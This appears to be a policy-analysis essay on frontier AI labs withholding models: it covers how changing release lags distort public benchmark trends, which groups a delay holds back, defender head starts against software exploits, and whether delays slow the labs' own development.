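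The rule also shortens the delay that Anthropic caused in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scores 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scores 162.5, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. If the two count as equal, Anthropic's restraint kept this level of general ability from the public for 58 days rather than 105. However, the index combines many abilities, and Anthropic was worried about hacking in particular.

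### How a changing lag distorts the visible trend

Outsiders mostly measure progress by testing released models. Epoch AI dates each model on its index by public release. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Suppose that the labs' best models improve by 14 points a year and that the public sees them some months late. If the lag stays the same, the public sees the same curve, only later, and measures the right pace. If the lag changes, the measured pace is wrong:

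visible pace = actual pace × (1 − rate at which the lag grows)

For example, if the lag grows from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months of progress in that year. If the labs advance 14 points a year, the visible pace is 14 × 8/12, or about 9.3 points a year. Progress seems to have slowed by a third, although the labs are moving as fast as before. The other 4.7 points are in models that outsiders haven't tested.

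The error reverses when the labs release the models they have been holding back. If they cut the lag from six months back to two within a single month, the public sees five months of progress in that time, and the best score rises by 5.8 points instead of the usual 1.2. This would look like a breakthrough, and people might credit whatever technique was new that month, even though nothing unusual had happened inside the labs.

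Forecasts based on public scores repeat the same error. For example, a forecaster might look at the year when the lag grew and predict another 9.3 points for the next year.

| What happens to the lag in the second year | Visible progress that year | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing, from six months to ten | 9.3 points | None |
| It stays at six months | 14 points | 4.7 points too low |
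| It falls back to two months | 18.7 points | 9.3 points too low |

Even in the first row, the forecaster is right only about released models. By the end of the second year, the labs' best models would be almost 12 points ahead of any model the public could test.

A shrinking release lag is very unlikely to explain all of the rise in Epoch AI's trend from 6 points a year to 14. For a true pace of 6 to look like 14, the lag would have had to shrink by 16 months every year. Epoch AI's faster trend covers about 21 months, so the lag would have had to start at 28 months or more, which is longer than even Google's wait with LaMDA. If the lag started at seven months, roughly the time OpenAI took to launch GPT-4 after training it, and fell to zero over the same period, a true pace of 6 would look like 8. Most of the acceleration must therefore be real, though progress inside the labs may have been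 somewhat faster or slower than 14 points a year.

A model that a lab has held back may not cause a visible jump when it comes out. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, the best public model in Epoch AI's table was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, with 156.2 points. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, Anthropic was about six points ahead of the best public model, or more than five months of progress. But Fable 5 raised the best public score by only 0.8 points in June, because OpenAI had released two models better than GPT-5.3 Codex in between. Someone looking only at the public scores would not know that Anthropic had been so far ahead.

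Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a fixed release lag hides more progress as the pace increases. A three-month lag hides 1.5 points at the old pace and 3.5 at the new one. He also expects the lag to grow, because preparing a model for release takes effort away from building the next one. Customers want skills that a lab's researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Pressure to earn revenue works against a longer lag, but if his forecast is right, public benchmarks will increasingly understate the pace inside labs.

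The public can learn about a model without being able to use it. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, warned that policymakers were "flying blind" about abilities emerging inside private companies, and proposed that the US government require labs to disclose more about their strongest internal models. Such disclosure would correct the distortion in forecasts and still let labs withhold dangerous models. Anthropic partly did this when it published a report describing Mythos Preview's hacking ability two months before the public could use a similar model.

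### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model delays some people more than others. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights or buy access through a middleman, while a small water company has to wait until somebody sells it a suitable product. Commey built a mathematical model to work out when restricting access mainly delays the people it is meant to protect.

The model gives each group a substitute rate, and the group's average wait for a substitute is one divided by that rate. In Commey's main example, capable attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait about 12 and a half months on average. Defenders, meaning the many people who maintain and protect software, have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. If a group has several independent ways to get a substitute, such as theft, distillation and a rival's release, its rate is the sum of the rates for each.

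Under these assumptions, withholding gives capable attackers more time with the ability than defenders exactly when the attackers' substitute rate is higher. A lab can also compare how much each group would gain from an immediate release:

expected gain after *t* years = usefulness to the group × *e*^(−substitute rate × *t*)

The second part of the formula is the chance that a member of the group would still have no substitute after *t* years. In Commey's example, that chance after one year is 39% for a capable attacker and 50% for a defender. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to what defenders can do than to what attackers can do, because a larger share of attackers would have found a substitute anyway.

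The lab may still be right to withhold the model, because the ability may be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's cases, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, release has added more ability to the attackers (0.68 units) than to the defenders (0.61 units).

The comparison also leaves out casual attackers, who would never steal or build a model but would misuse one that was easy to get. Almost none of them would find a substitute if the model weren't released, so the release gives them nearly all of the benefit. Many of the people who misused Grok's image editor were probably casual attackers. The comparison also omits the disadvantage that published weights can't be recalled.

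Commey therefore compares four policies by the total benefit and harm they would cause. With the example's numbers, the best policy is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights 1.7 years later. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards is a close second. Restricting access permanently is clearly worse, and publishing with almost no safeguards is the worst.

This ranking changes easily with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded open weights was the best option in 44%, defenders-first in 31%, restricted access in 18% and minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on the range of assumptions Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. When he widened the range, restricted access was best in 32% of combinations, almost as often as safeguarded open weights.

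Nobody has measured the substitute rates, so a lab can't use the model to decide what to do. The model is more useful for testing a lab's argument. A lab that says a delay will gain time should be able to say which attackers the delay will hold back, how they might get a substitute, and how many defenders will also have to wait.

### Giving defenders a head start

A lab can try to delay attackers without delaying defenders by giving defenders access first. Delaney and Acharya proposed this in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. They called the time between a model's first internal use and its release an "adaptation buffer" and suggested security firms use it to find and fix flaws.

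A head start helps only if defenders finish the repairs before attackers get a similar model elsewhere and before the lab releases its own. In Commey's main example, selected defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. If the lab gives them 63 days, the time between Glasswing's announcement and Fable 5's release, a typical defender has about a one in three chance of finishing in time. With a year, the chance rises to 70%, but it can't go above 72% however long the lab waits, because some attackers will find a substitute first. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, even a year gives only an 11% chance.

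*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) looks for the best length for a head start by modelling a race over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each side attempts its next step once a week, and a better AI model raises its chance of success. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average.

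Their estimates for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, show why the order of access matters. The table gives the average time each side needs per flaw, calculated from those estimates. It doesn't account for attackers working backwards from a finished patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit is ready after | Defender's patch ships after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
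| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker's lead grows from a week and a half to three weeks. When only the defender has it, the patch ships first. Landolt and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved the whole game. Defenders benefited much more from being ahead of attackers than from having a better model. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders ended up hardly better off.

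For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks when the two sides were racing over two flaws, and 12 weeks when they were racing over one. The 24-week head start cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate release to everyone. When the researchers varied their estimates, some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which pair of models they compared.

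Those estimates came from a language model. Nobody has measured how often AI helps someone finish a patch or an exploit in a given week, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each role got the same test results and estimated the chance of success at each step. Five roles played by one model are much less independent than five people, and may all make the same mistake. The researchers varied the estimates only by about as much as the five roles disagreed, so the 80% to 95% range probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

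The number of days is even less reliable. It depends on how much the lab loses from each week of delay, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume. They say their model identifies a good strategy but not a precise length of time. They also assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the head start ends, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with safeguards, only 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

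The general argument is stronger than the numbers because it rests on the well-established point that defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. The record number of serious flaws that organisations disclosed in June 2026 also suggests that the Glasswing partners used their head start. But the argument applies mainly to software, where defenders can use the dangerous ability itself to remove the weakness. A head start with a voice cloner would help much less, because defenders can't remove a frightened parent's vulnerability to a faked call the way they can fix a software flaw.

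### Whether delays slow development itself

A release delay could also slow the labs themselves, because a lab that hasn't seen a competitor's new product has less reason to hurry. OpenAI tried to estimate this effect before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. It had finished training the model in August 2022, then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. It waited partly because it feared starting a race in which labs would lower their safety standards and develop AI sooner, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

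OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's launch would affect signs of a race between AI labs. They predicted that a further six-month delay would reduce the risk of a race, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI published the direction of these effects but not their size. It added that recent launches had shown that keeping quiet can have limited effect, particularly when a model offers something new that anyone can try. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by raising demand there for competing products.

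OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months. The forecast is fairly believable because it went against the company's own decision, but nobody can check it because the later launch never happened. Waiting would probably have left the public without an equally good model for those six months, since GPT-4 led the index for about a year.

Delaying training may slow development only slightly, though it might be expected to have a more direct effect than delaying release. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. The model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works, put the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

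The effect is small partly because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use them when training starts. Other labs also keep working, and the date a capability is first developed, like the date it is first released, depends on whichever lab is earliest. If Anthropic would have reached some dangerous ability ten days before its nearest competitor, a six-week delay could postpone the first arrival by at most ten days. Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race can still be true, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead even if the delay hardly changes when the first lab gets there.

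Lifland expects a larger slowdown from waiting periods, during which a lab can't use a new model to develop its successors. The table shows his group's median estimates of how long these periods would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
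| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model and stops the lab from using its best research tool. The estimates are very uncertain and assume that labs follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer waiting period, Lifland also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. He wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and low estimates support that view, but he still thinks Anthropic's 14 days are worth having.

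Delaying a release can slow a lab's research by reducing the money it has for computing. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on computing for research, and a new model would bring in an extra $500 million of profit a month. Holding the model for three months would cost the lab $1.5 billion. If it would have spent all of that on research computing, it loses about 27 days' worth. But the delay also frees the chips that would have served the new model, and the lab can use them for research. When chips are scarcer than money, the delay may not slow research at all.

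Another reply is that other labs may copy one lab's restraint. In September, Amodei described Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published two days after Amodei announced the training delay, includes a section on OpenAI's wish to pace development too. If all the leading labs delayed together, no competitor would arrive first, and the effect could be much larger than Lifland's two to three days. But OpenAI had paused its own training in August and September, before Anthropic acted, so it was not simply following Anthropic. Both companies may have been reacting to the same incidents and political pressure.

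Using a withheld model internally may also speed up the lab's own work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. In the post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he said his team had become so productive that it moved some plans forward by six months. However, he was promoting a model that OpenAI had just begun to sell, and he described product plans rather than a measured gain in research.

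If a new model makes researchers 20% faster, a lab that keeps it private for 90 days does 108 days' worth of work in that time, while its competitors do 90. If the lab releases the model at once, its competitors can do 108 days' worth too. A release delay therefore slows the competitors but not the leading lab, which moves faster if it also avoids the work of preparing a product.

To remove this advantage, Patel proposes forbidding a lab from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too untrustworthy for customers is even less suitable for building the next generation. Under his rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview for AI research in February 2026. If it had still released Fable 5 on 9 June, it would have had to wait until 7 September.

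The rule would slow the leading lab and keep the public closer to the frontier. But it would also give the lab a new reason to hurry, because every day spent improving the filters would delay its own research as well as its sales. Patel accepts that labs should take time to build safeguards before a release. For his rule to work, someone other than the lab would probably have to decide when those safeguards were good enough.
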